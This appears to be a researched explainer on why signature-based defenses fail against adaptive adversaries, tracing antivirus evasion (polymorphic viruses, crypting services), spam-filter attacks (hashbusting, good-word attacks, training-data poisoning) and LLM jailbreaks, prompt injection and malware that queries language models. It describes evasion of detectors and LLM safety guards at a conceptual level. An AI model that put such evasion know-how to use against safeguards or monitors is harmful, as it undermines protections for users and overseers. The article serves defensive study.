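# Why signature-based defenses fail against adaptive adversaries in machine learning systems

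## What is a signature, and what makes an attacker adaptive?

A signature-based defense blocks an attack when it matches a record of an earlier one. With antivirus software, for example, a vendor analyzes a malicious file, stores a fingerprint of it and sends the fingerprint to customers' computers, which then block any file that matches. Network monitors and spam filters have worked in the same way, and so do some of the filters that companies place around large language models. The method is cheap and rarely blocks anything harmless. But many attacks still work after small changes, and the changed version may no longer match the record.

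Machine learning seemed to offer a remedy because a system that learns its rules from examples can recognize an unrecorded attack if it is similar enough to recorded ones. Such a system may still fail to keep up with attackers who study the defense and respond to it, a problem researchers have worked on since at least 2004, first for spam filters and later for image classifiers and language models.

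### From exact copies to learned rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *signature* in several ways in its online glossary. One definition is a "recognizable, distinguishing pattern associated with an attack", such as a string of bytes in a virus. Another is a set of characteristics that identify known malware (malicious software) and "some new variants" of it. How many new variants a signature identifies depends on the kind of signature, which can range from very exact to very general.

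The most exact kind of signature is a file hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing one character of the file gives a very different string. A stored hash therefore identifies only one file and its exact copies. Griffin, Schneider and colleagues reported in *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection* (2009) that one hash at the antivirus company Symantec typically covered a single malware sample. They wanted to replace hashes with byte sequences, short stretches of a program's code that may recur in many variants of the same malware. Their system used sequences of 48 bytes. Shorter sequences would have covered more malware but also appeared more often in harmless programs. They also built signatures from several separate pieces of code, which worked better but took longer to check.

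A text pattern is looser still, because it fixes some words or characters and leaves the rest open. A similarity match measures how far a new input is from a stored attack and blocks it if the distance is below a threshold. The most general of these is the classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Its developers train it on past attacks and harmless material, and it then scores each new input by how closely it resembles the attacks.

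A detector is any separate program or model that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. A detector that guards a language model is often called a safety classifier. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such guards, sorts them by technique into rule-based guards, model-based guards that use statistical models or classifiers, and guards that use another language model to judge the text.

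### One sentence, several rules

Suppose the managers of a message board want to stop people from announcing that the picnic starts at noon. The announcement stands in for an attack. Someone has already posted "The picnic starts at noon." and the managers store that sentence as a signature. Exact matching blocks every further copy, but it lets through "The picnic starts at noon!", which differs by one character and means the same thing. So the managers broaden the rule to block any message in which "picnic" appears somewhere before a word that begins with "no".

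| Message | Announces the noon start? | Exact match | Looser pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picnic starts at noon. | Yes | Blocks | Blocks |
| The picnic starts at noon! | Yes | Passes | Blocks |
| The picnic starts at 12. | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| The picnic has no vegetarian food. | No | Passes | Blocks |
| Bring a coat on Sunday. | No | Passes | Passes |

An attack a detector lets through is a false negative, and a harmless input it flags is a false positive. The exact match misses two of the three announcements and flags nothing harmless. The looser pattern misses only one, but it also blocks a complaint about the food. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags, is one in two, which is too high for any real operator. According to Griffin and colleagues, Symantec required a rate below 0.1% for its signatures, and even 0.1% would mean a thousand false alarms in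 a million harmless files.

Matching by similarity has the same trade-off. One simple measure of distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. By that measure, the version with the exclamation mark is one edit away from the stored sentence, and the version with "12" is four edits away. The harmless sentence "The picnic starts at nine." gives a different time but is only three edits away, so any threshold wide enough to catch the version with "12" will also block it.

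Readers of all three announcements learn that the picnic starts at noon. That message is the announcements' invariant, a property that an attack must keep in order to work. The rules so far test only for wording, which the poster can change while keeping the message the same.

Suppose the managers train a classifier on thousands of old messages. It may learn that "noon", "12" and "midday" occur in the same places, and so block an announcement in words that nobody has stored. This improves on the hash, but the classifier still learns about attacks only from examples, and the managers have no guarantee about messages unlike those examples. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters more in security than in most tasks, where a model that fits its examples too closely is still of some use because familiar cases keep coming. Security cannot rely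 on such "good faith" generalization, the paper argues, because attacks are open-ended and real ones will eventually fall outside whatever the developers collected.

Changing any character of an input is enough to evade a hash, but only some changes evade a classifier. That difference may decide whether an attacker who tries once succeeds. An attacker who can try a thousand times needs to find only one change that the classifier misses.

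### The attacker's knowledge and means

An adaptive adversary is an attacker who knows or probes the defense and changes the attack to get past it. On the message board, this is the person who sees a post disappear, replaces "noon" with "12" and posts again. They can do this without inside knowledge, just by seeing which messages stay up.

A threat model states what someone building or testing a defense assumes about the attacker. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, an attacker who makes an adversarial example, an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, may aim for any wrong label or a particular one. For capabilities, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists limits on the number of queries, computing power and time. A defense that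 holds for a hundred queries may not hold for a hundred thousand, so a claim of robustness is hard to interpret unless it specifies these limits.

The two standard cases for an attacker's knowledge are white-box access, which is full knowledge of a model's internals, and black-box access, which is only the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box access lies in between. The attacker might know the model's general design but not its parameters, the numbers set by training. Nasr and colleagues also split the black-box case by whether the system returns a score with each answer or only the answer. The score helps an attacker because it shows whether a change brought a blocked input closer to passing.

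*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide to the field's terms, classifies adaptive attacks as white-box because the attacker knows which defenses are in place. But attackers can also adapt with much less knowledge. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to evade it. They gave efficient methods for doing this against linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of an input, and demonstrated them on spam data.

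### Attacks on language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developer trained or set it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for a wide range of forbidden requests. A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that make the model act against its user's intent. In a jailbreak, as Nasr and colleagues put it, the user works against the model's designer, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. Vassilev and colleagues call the hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection, because they also recognize a direct kind that the user types in.

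Red teaming is a structured effort to find a system's flaws, often by attacking it as an adversary would. People have done much of this work by hand. An automated red-teaming model searches for inputs that defeat another AI model's safeguards.

The usual measure of all such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attack goals, in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the model produces harmful content. They separately report the share that gets past the guard. The two figures can differ because an attacker can disguise a request so thoroughly that neither the guard nor the model can interpret it.

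It also matters whether the rate refers to attempts or to goals. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Against a defense that stops 99% of attempts (*p* = 1%), the attacker's chance is about 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. An adaptive adversary should do better than this formula implies, since it can learn from each failure.

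### Who moves first

Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker knows how their systems work. The assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in an 1883 treatise on military ciphers that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a wiki article, also gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version, "The enemy knows the system." The assumption is realistic because systems do end up in enemy hands, and the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as the ways this happens.

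A cipher can meet this demand because it has a key. Everyone may know the method so long as the key stays secret, and guessing a good key takes more computing power than anyone has. The nearest thing a detector has to a key is its exact list of signatures or its classifier's parameters, and an attacker who can query the detector learns something about these from every answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) accepts that a defender may keep a limited amount of information secret, but calls it unreasonable to rely on hiding the design of the defense, even when the attacker has only black-box access. It is also not enough for an attack to take effort. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense is not secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

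White-box tests assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense. Real attackers rarely do, as Lowd and Meek note, so these tests are a poor forecast of how many attacks will succeed in the near term. Full knowledge is still the right assumption for judging whether a defense will hold once somebody has good reason to break it, because a defense that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one. The reverse does not follow, so stopping a less informed attacker is not evidence that the defense would stop a fully informed one.

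Kerckhoffs's principle also implies that the defender moves first, by releasing a filter or a model, and the attacker then responds to it. Let *D*(*x*) be 1 if the detector lets attack *x* through and 0 if it blocks it. A static evaluation tests the defense on a fixed set of attacks, made before the defense existed or without regard to it, and reports the average of *D*(*x*) over that set. An adaptive adversary starts from the finished detector and searches among all inputs that would still achieve the goal for one with *D*(*x*) = 1. The average can be zero even when many such inputs exist. On the message board, a static test with a hundred copies of the original sentence would give the exact-match filter a perfect score.

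Defenders can anticipate part of the attacker's response. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks against their own model while training it and add them, correctly labeled, to the training data. Some of the exchange between attacker and defender then happens before release, but the finished model is still a fixed target for later attackers.

A machine learning developer ordinarily trains a model on one part of a dataset, tests it on another, and expects similar accuracy in use because the same process produces all the data. This assumes that the process does not change in response to the model, just as the weather does not change when a forecaster adopts a new model. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), pointed out that essentially all data mining methods made this assumption, and that it fails for spam, fraud and network intrusion, where people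 deliberately change the data to evade the classifier. The classifier's accuracy can then drop quickly after release, even if the original test was sound. According to Domingos (2004), in the abstract of a talk on that work, the only remedy at the time was to rebuild the classifier repeatedly by hand.

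## What happened when antivirus software relied on signatures?

Antivirus companies had been rebuilding their detectors by hand since the late 1980s, when viruses began to spread on floppy disks. Carey Nachenberg, an engineer at Symantec, described the early years of this work in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997). He put the number of viruses for DOS, then the common operating system for personal computers, at more than 10,000 by November 1996, up from only a handful of PC viruses six years earlier. The viruses had also become harder to detect. Nachenberg attributed this partly to the antivirus companies, since each improvement in detection led virus authors to invent a new disguise.

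### Exact copies and encrypted viruses

A computer virus is a program that attaches copies of itself to other programs. The first file-infecting viruses made exact copies, so any sequence of instructions unique to a virus could serve as its signature. Antivirus software searched every program on the computer for every signature it had.

At first the main difficulty was speed, because computers of the day took a long time to search whole programs for hundreds of signatures. Researchers noticed that almost all viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the infected file, so a scanner could find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file. Later scanners followed the program from its entry point, the first instruction the computer carries out, because almost all viruses took control there. This shortcut was better justified than the first, since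 a virus that took control anywhere else might never run.

Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body, which does the virus's work, and a short routine that decrypts the body when the infected program starts. Most of these viruses used a new key for each infection, so a signature taken from one copy's body would not match the next. But the decryption routine had to be readable for the computer to run it, and the virus copied it unchanged, so researchers began to take their signatures from the routine instead.

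This worked in most cases, but the routines were small. A typical one offered about 10 to 15 distinct bytes, compared with the 48 that Symantec's later system used for its signatures. Ten bytes can take about 10^24 values, so a harmless program would almost never match by chance if code were random, but one that unpacks its own data may use a very similar loop. Nachenberg reported that this made false alarms more likely, and checking whether each infection was real took time and money. Scanners also confused one virus with another more often.

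Symantec's engineers added a second check, called x-raying. When the scanner found a suspicious routine, it tried several simple ways of decrypting the code that followed and looked for the virus inside. This often worked because many virus writers had used weak encryption. It gave the scanner much more than a dozen bytes to match, but a virus writer could defeat it by choosing a stronger cipher.

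### Polymorphic viruses and generic decryption

A polymorphic virus also generates a new decryption routine for each infection. The routines do the same job with different instructions, so no fixed sequence of bytes remains visible. One of the first such viruses, 1260, appeared around 1990, according to *Human and technical ingenuity will be required to defeat shape-shifting malware* (Walker, 2015). The mutation engine, the part of the virus that generates the routines, was hard to write because random changes would usually have broken the program. It had to produce code that looked random but still worked. Nachenberg wrote that virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate engine, which was usually far more complex than the rest of the virus. Some engines could produce "billions of billions of billions" of different routines, too many to list.

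Antivirus companies first responded by writing a separate detection program for each difficult engine. Each program checked the start of a file for the kind of instructions that engine produced. Writing one required thorough analysis by a trained researcher. The programs often slowed the scanner down and, like the looser pattern on the message board, were prone to false alarms.

By 1997 several companies had adopted generic decryption, which gets a virus to decrypt itself instead of trying to recognize its disguise. The scanner runs a suspect file in an emulator, a simulated computer where the program can't affect the real one. If the file contains a polymorphic virus, the virus's decryption routine soon starts to decrypt its body in the simulated memory. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the parts of memory that the program has changed for ordinary signatures of virus bodies. Once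 the body appears, the scanner can identify the virus exactly.

The method worked because every encrypted virus had to decrypt itself before it could run and do harm, no matter how its writer varied the key and the routine. The scanner therefore did not need to break the encryption, however complicated it was.

Generic decryption also relied on the decrypted body being the same in every copy. Nachenberg described this as a feature of all polymorphic viruses at the time, but later virus authors did not have to keep it. Rutgers University's course notes *Defenses Against Malware* describe metamorphic malware, which rewrites its whole program from one copy to the next while keeping its function. An emulator can still run such a program, but the code it reveals may not match any stored signature.

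For a while the new method favored the defenders. Researchers could add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months, while the virus's author still had to spend weeks on the engine. Nachenberg judged that polymorphic viruses were under control, though the wider contest with virus writers was far from won.

The main limit was time. Most files on most computers are clean, so a scanner cannot run each file until a virus appears and has to decide when to stop. According to Nachenberg, running each file for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but scanning a computer with 10,000 programs would take about 35 days; stopping after 15 instructions would be fast but could miss any virus that began with instructions that did nothing. Wherever the company sets the limit, a virus that takes longer to decrypt itself will pass. Nachenberg compared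 the choice to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved no program can always solve. Fred Cohen had also proved in the 1980s that no program can detect every virus without error.

Emulators also differ from real computers. One that imitated a particular processor might fail to run a virus written for an older model, so the virus would stay encrypted in the emulator but still work on older machines. Simulating all of the roughly 20 processor types for every file would have made the scanner too slow to use. Nachenberg warned that viruses that resisted generic decryption were potentially no harder to write than existing ones. The invariant held, since every working virus did decrypt itself on its victim's computer, but the scanner could check for this only briefly and in an imperfect copy of that computer.

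### The delay before a signature exists

In the 2000s attackers began to generate variants on their own servers, so the malware no longer had to carry a mutation engine. The best-known case is the Storm worm of 2007, which had more than 40,000 distinct variants, according to Computerwoche's *RSA*, an article on new threats to antivirus tools. The attackers released the variants in short waves, and each variant had often infected its victims and stopped circulating before a signature for it came out. Eugene Kaspersky, founder of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, described malicious programs on websites that changed with every download. Defenders could collect the variants but could not study the engine that produced them, because it never left the attacker's server.

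An antivirus company can write a signature for a piece of malware only after somebody finds a sample, often because it has already infected a computer. The company then needs time to prepare, test and distribute the signature.

The effect of this delay depends on how long the malware circulates. Suppose people encounter a variant at a steady rate for *L* hours, and the signature arrives after *d* hours. The signature protects a fraction 1 − *d*/*L* of them, or nobody if *d* is at least *L*. With a delay of 12 hours, it protects 95% of the people who encounter a variant that circulates for ten days, and nobody who encounters one that circulates for six hours. An antivirus company can reduce *d* by working faster, but the attacker chooses *L*. Beebone, a malicious program whose network the FBI and Europol took down in 2015, could change its form up to 19 times a day, as Walker reported, or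 about once every 76 minutes.

Attackers also learned to test malware before releasing it. Krebs on Security (2014), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, described "crypting" services that checked a customer's malware against all the antivirus products on the market and kept disguising it until none of them detected it. Some automated this process. Krebs considered these services the main reason an antivirus product would probably miss a malicious email attachment opened in the first 12 to 24 hours after it was sent.

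A crypting service is an adaptive adversary that can test malware against the detectors it is trying to evade. Antivirus companies sell these detectors to anyone, so the service can buy a copy of each and query it as often as it likes without alerting the company or risking a failed attack. A product can therefore score perfectly on a static evaluation and still miss malware released the same day.

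### Counting the variants

AV-TEST, a German institute that tests security software, registers over 450,000 new malicious and potentially unwanted programs every day, according to its current *Malware* statistics. AV-TEST was already publishing this round number in July 2022, so it is weak evidence of recent growth. Kaspersky detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, up 7% from 2024, according to The Daily Star's *Half a million malicious files detected per day in 2025*.

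Most of the increase since Nachenberg's time seems to have come before 2013. Roger Thompson, a researcher at the testing company ICSA Labs, spoke of 300,000 new samples a day in eSecurity Planet's *As Malware Evolves, Are AV Signatures Still Relevant?* (2013). AV-TEST's *Current risk scenario* gives 143,974,553 new samples for 2015, or about 394,000 a day. AV-TEST's *Heightened threat scenario* (2019) gives a slightly lower rate for 2018, 376,639 a day. These counts come from different collections and do not all include the same kinds of program, so the comparison is rough.

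The totals also count files, and a single malicious program that changes with every download can add thousands. Thompson thought that most of the samples detected on a given day were probably not active in the wild, and AV-TEST notes that many are active only briefly. The totals therefore overstate the number of separate threats. But the number of files is what matters to a defender who needs a new signature for each variant. AV-TEST now registers about as many files every half hour as the number of viruses Nachenberg counted for all the years up to 1996.

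### What Symantec meant by "dead"

In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at the antivirus pioneer Symantec, told *The Wall Street Journal* that antivirus software "is dead". He said that antivirus programs missed about 55% of attacks (PBS, 2014). He soon explained his "dead" remark to *Fortune*, which reported his view that antivirus "alone is not enough" (Hackett, 2014). Dye estimated that traditional methods still caught more than 45% of threats.

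Symantec had commercial reasons to change its message. Antivirus products still brought in more than 40% of its revenue, but that income was falling, and the company was introducing services to help businesses detect and respond to intrusions. Other estimates from the time differ widely. RedSocks, a Dutch malware detection company cited by PBS, found that antivirus software missed more than 25% of malicious files in early 2014. John Prisco, whose company Triumfant sold an alternative to signatures, told eSecurity Planet that traditional antivirus might stop as much as 20% of attacks. All three sources had something to sell, and they were measuring different things. The age of the malware alone could explain a large difference, since a scanner that misses most malware released that day may catch nearly all malware from a month earlier.

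Dye was also describing a change that had mostly happened already. Thompson had said in 2013 that every product on the market had a behavioral layer, which judges a program by what it does. Krebs traced the change further back, to the years when antivirus companies bought technology for "heuristic detection", which looks for suspicious features instead of exact matches. Heuristic detection made evasion harder, and in his account criminals responded by building an industry of crypting services to do the extra work.

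### How products work now

A current antivirus product combines several methods. According to the Rutgers notes, it first allows files with a valid digital signature from a trusted publisher and blocks files that match known malware. It scores the remaining files for suspicious features, such as an unusual structure or an odd combination of system functions. It then runs files with high scores in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. The product also monitors programs already running on the computer and may send samples to the vendor's servers for further analysis. Some systems use classifiers trained on records of how programs behave.

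A scanner that uses generic decryption runs a program and waits for known code to appear. Behavioral detection goes further and looks for actions that the malware cannot do without. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, has to find and encrypt those files, whatever its own code looks like. Behavioral detection therefore works even against metamorphic malware and programs that nobody has seen before.

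However, harmless programs do many of the same things. Backup software, for instance, reads large numbers of files and may encrypt the copies. A behavioral detector needs a threshold for when such activity counts as suspicious, and a strict threshold produces false alarms. Thompson said vendors had stayed with signatures partly for this reason, because a behavioral alert tends to lead to a customer support call, whereas a signature match usually just blocks the file.

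Malware authors have adapted to sandboxes too. Some malware behaves normally if it finds signs that it is running in a sandbox, and some waits hours or days before doing anything harmful. These tactics exploit the weaknesses Nachenberg identified in emulators, which differ from real computers and can run a program for only a limited time.

Signatures, including lists of file hashes, are still used alongside newer methods because they quickly and reliably detect malware that has not changed. Krebs noted that some criminals use a bad crypting service or none at all. Prisco similarly said that signatures stop amateurs but are useless against states such as Russia and China.

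### Malware that uses language models to rewrite itself

The mutation engines of the 1990s took skilled people weeks or months to write. A language model can rewrite a program on request, so it could give malware authors a similar ability with much less effort. In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks state-backed and criminal hackers, reported the first malware that queries a language model while running.

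The example closest to a polymorphic virus was PROMPTFLUX, which asked Google's Gemini model for new versions of its own code. One version was meant to use Gemini to rewrite its entire source code every hour, probably to evade signatures. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing. Some features were incomplete, its author had disabled the self-modification function, and it had no demonstrated ability to compromise a victim's computer or network. It also had to contact Gemini to change its form, which gave it a new invariant. Google disabled the accounts and other assets associated with it.

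Google listed five malware families with new AI features and had seen three of them in real operations. Those three used AI for purposes other than rewriting their own code. For example, PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine, queried a model for commands to collect documents and system information. Google classed the other two, PROMPTFLUX and the ransomware PROMPTLOCK, as experimental. PROMPTLOCK was a proof of concept by university researchers that the security company ESET first mistook for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

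The group's assessment changed only gradually over the following months. The February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described HONESTCUE, which obtained part of its code from Gemini while running. The group judged it to be probably another proof of concept and had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from such experiments. The May 2026 edition reported that AI had sped up the development of polymorphic malware, but still called the use of AI for disguise "often experimental". Two programs used against Ukrainian organizations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, contained large amounts of harmless code that a language model had written as camouflage. The camouflage in LONGSTREAM included 32 separate checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time. Because the model had written this code before the attack, the malware did not need to contact it later.

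*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) supports the view that AI has so far made little difference to detection. In this study, Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on the computers of the company's customers, and its products detected all 12 with methods they already used against ordinary malware, such as sandboxes and behavioral analysis. Most of the other samples were proofs of concept, security tests or conventional malware with an AI product's name attached. Unit 42 concluded that AI affects how people write malware but not how the malware behaves when it runs. It did see signs of faster development in FunkSec, a ransomware program that appeared in seven versions within six days.

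The study is weaker evidence about malware that rewrites itself. Unit 42 measured how common the samples were by searching its customers' records for their 405 exact file hashes. A program that changed on every computer would have a different hash on each, so the search would have missed nearly all its copies. The records also ended in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX.

By November 2026 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* had turned to systems that carry out attacks with little human direction. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that one of them examined newly released software updates to learn which flaws they fixed, then attacked computers that had not yet installed them. Google did not disclose how many of these attacks had succeeded. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said that most attackers were still exploiting known, unfixed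 weaknesses, only much faster and on a larger scale. This speed also makes the delay before a signature arrives more harmful, because an attacker can reach more computers in that time.

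## Did spam filters that learn do better than lists of known spam?

Email users can shorten the delay before a signature exists by warning one another. A spammer usually sends the same advertisement to many people, so reports from the first few recipients can protect the rest. Vipul's Razor, a free network started by the programmer Vipul Ved Prakash, worked this way. According to the project's description, which Slashdot quoted in 2001, a user's software computed a 20-character hash of each spam message and sent it to a shared catalog. Other users' software then blocked any mail that matched.

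### Shared fingerprints and random text

A catalog that anyone can add to is open to false reports. Prakash told Haskins (2005), in an interview for *ISPadmin*, that Razor guarded against these by giving trust points to people whose reports agreed with those of already trusted users. Their reports then counted toward a score for each signature, from −100 (legitimate) to 100 (spam). A spammer who wanted to get an advertisement marked as legitimate first had to earn trust by reporting other people's spam correctly. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse, a similar network, only counted how many copies of a message the participating mail servers had received, and left it to others to separate spam from newsletters that people wanted.

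Both networks relied on recognizing copies of a message, so spammers began adding random text to each copy to change its hash, a trick called hashbusting. Spam Resource's *What is Hashbusting?* (2010) describes nonsense made of dictionary words and passages from old books. Apache SpamAssassin (2004), the project behind a free spam filter, noted that early random strings often had a fixed length or position, so its developers could easily write rules to detect them. Spammers then had to make the text more random.

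Razor's second version hashed only one passage of each message, chosen by a random number that changed from time to time. According to the Razor documentation, spammers could not exploit this scheme because they would not know which part to change. The number worked somewhat like a cipher's key, but it could not help against a spammer who varied the whole text. The Storm botnet, a network of computers infected by the Storm worm, did roughly that. Its operators sent out templates and word lists, from which each infected computer generated a different message for every address (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, *Spamalytics*, 2008).

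Fingerprints still caught most spam in 2005. Prakash put Razor's accuracy at about 90% and claimed at least 98% for his company Cloudmark's commercial products, which used more kinds of signature. These were a vendor's figures, and the few percent missed could still be a lot of messages.

### Adding up the evidence of words

Graham (2002), a programmer, had predicted in *A Plan for Spam* that spammers would respond to fingerprints with fill-in-the-blank messages. He had also spent six months writing rules by hand. Blocking every message with the word "click" would have caught 79.7% of his spam with a false positive rate of 1.2%, but the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. He then let a program work out the rules from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) traced the first papers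 on this idea to a 1998 conference.

A Bayesian filter estimates how probable it is that a message is spam, given the words in it. For each word, the program calculates a likelihood ratio *r*, the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. It then multiplies the ratios together:

odds of spam = prior odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

The prior odds are the odds that a message is spam before the filter examines its words. Multiplying is correct only if words occur independently within spam and within legitimate mail. They don't, which is why researchers call the method "naive" Bayes, but it often works well.

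Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the prior odds are 1 to 1, and a message contains four words with ratios of 20, 10, 0.5 and 0.5. The odds that it is spam are 20 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 to 1, a probability of 98%. The spammer now adds seven ordinary words, each twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each word halves the odds, so they fall to 50/128, or about 0.39 to 1. The probability is now about 28%, although the advertisement is unchanged. Graham's filter blocked messages with a probability above 90%, so three added words would have been enough to get past it.

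Graham's design made this harder than the example suggests. His filter considered only the 15 words with the most extreme probabilities, so a spammer could not get past it just by adding mildly innocent words. He also wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, was strong evidence of legitimate mail for Graham but would have meant little for most people, so a spammer would have needed to choose different words for each recipient.

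Graham reported that, on his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked nothing legitimate. But he cautioned that "spam evolves" and asked how well spammers could do if they knew exactly how the filter worked. He argued that spammers always have to deliver a sales pitch, so spam will look different from a person's ordinary mail unless that mail also consists of sales pitches. But the filter measured the pitch only through individual words, so a spammer could keep all the incriminating words and outweigh them with innocent ones.

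### How many good words does a spammer need?

Spammers soon tried to get past filters that learn by adding random text to their messages. Anthony Baxter, a developer of the Bayesian filter SpamBayes, estimated that at least half of the spam he looked at contained a paragraph or two of "random blather", according to a January 2004 report on the mailing list Information Security News. Until shortly before then, he had seen only one or two such messages a week.

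In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through each of two filters. They trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled as spam or legitimate. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up weighted words but chooses the weights to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. They set both to a false positive rate of 10%, which they thought was partly due to users' labeling mistakes.

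Random dictionary words made matters worse for the spammer. So much spam already contained them that, on average, a dictionary word had become evidence of spam. Both filters had thus learned to recognize a disguise that defeats a hash, without anyone writing a rule for it. Words chosen with more care did work:

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public texts, without testing the filter | 112 words | 149 words |
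| By testing, accepting any good words | 59 words (3,083 test messages) | 20 words (4,262 test messages) |
| By testing, looking for the best words | 29 words (61,982 test messages) | 9 words (68,987 test messages) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter in an ordinary test, but it was much weaker against a spammer who could send test messages, because it gave some innocent words very large weights. Whether the testing is worthwhile depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million advertisements through, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

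They doubted that a filter could detect the added words, since a spammer can hide them in plausible text. A filter that deliberately gave inconsistent answers would not help much either, because the spammer can repeat each test and average the results. Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective.

When spam included good words, meaning words typical of legitimate email, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less of it, depending on how the spammer had found the words, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. Lowd and Meek then retrained each filter with 5,000 extra messages, in which the spam contained the good words. The retrained filters blocked about as much spam as the originals had before the attack. In the worst case they blocked 0.15% less, and in most cases slightly more.

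Lowd and Meek called these results preliminary. The experiment shows that a filter can recover from an attack after retraining on examples of it, but they did not let the spammer search for new words against the retrained filter. They wrote that they assume "(and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining has the same delay as signatures because the defender must first see examples of the attack, but one retrained filter can recognize many messages that nobody has reported.

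### Anticipating the spammer's reply

A year earlier, Dalvi and colleagues had tried to remove the delay by predicting the spammer's next move. They described spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's owner. The spammer gains something from each message that gets through but loses something with every change to it, since a heavily altered advertisement sells less. The owner loses a little from each spam message the filter misses and much more from each legitimate message it blocks.

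The spammer's best strategy is to find the cheapest set of changes that gets a message past the filter, and to make them only if they cost less than the message would gain. If the filter's owner knows the costs, they can calculate this disguise for any message. For each incoming message *x*′, the improved filter considers every spam message *x* that the spammer would have turned into *x*′, and adds up their probabilities:

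*P*(*x*′ after disguise | spam) = sum of *P*(*x* | spam) over all *x* whose best disguise is *x*′

The filter assumes that a spammer leaves a message unchanged if it already passes or isn't worth disguising, and otherwise adds the most useful innocent words. A message with those words added therefore becomes suspicious.

In one experiment, researchers mixed 481 spam messages with 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list and let a spammer add up to 20 words to each spam message. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. A filter that anticipated the attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the one that anticipated the attack missed 164.

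These gains depend on strong assumptions. Each player knew the other's costs, and the spammer knew the ordinary filter in full but believed that it would not change in response. The filter's owner assumed that the spammer would play perfectly and had not tampered with the training data. Lowd and Meek criticized these assumptions, taken together, as unrealistic. The setup also reverses the usual order of moves, because the spammer optimized against the old filter and then met the new one.

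Dalvi and colleagues also simulated many rounds of the game, with the spammer studying the latest filter each time, and the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. Once the spammer had overused a set of innocent words, the next filter treated them as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Filters then stopped associating those words with spam, and the spammer used them again. The improved filter outperformed an ordinary one in every round, but its performance kept switching between two levels.

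### Attacking the filter's training data

Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed that an organization regularly retrains SpamBayes on the mail it receives. An attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, and the organization correctly labels the messages as spam. After retraining, the filter treats those words as evidence of spam and misfiles legitimate mail. The attacker may hope to annoy people into turning the filter off.

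By controlling 1% of the training messages, the attacker made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the effort, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained about six times as many words as all the other mail combined, so a limit on message length might have stopped this version of the attack.

In a narrower attack, the attacker tried to keep a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, from its recipient by sending spam containing words that the email was likely to include. An attacker who knew only 30% of the words could change how the filter classified 60% of the targeted messages.

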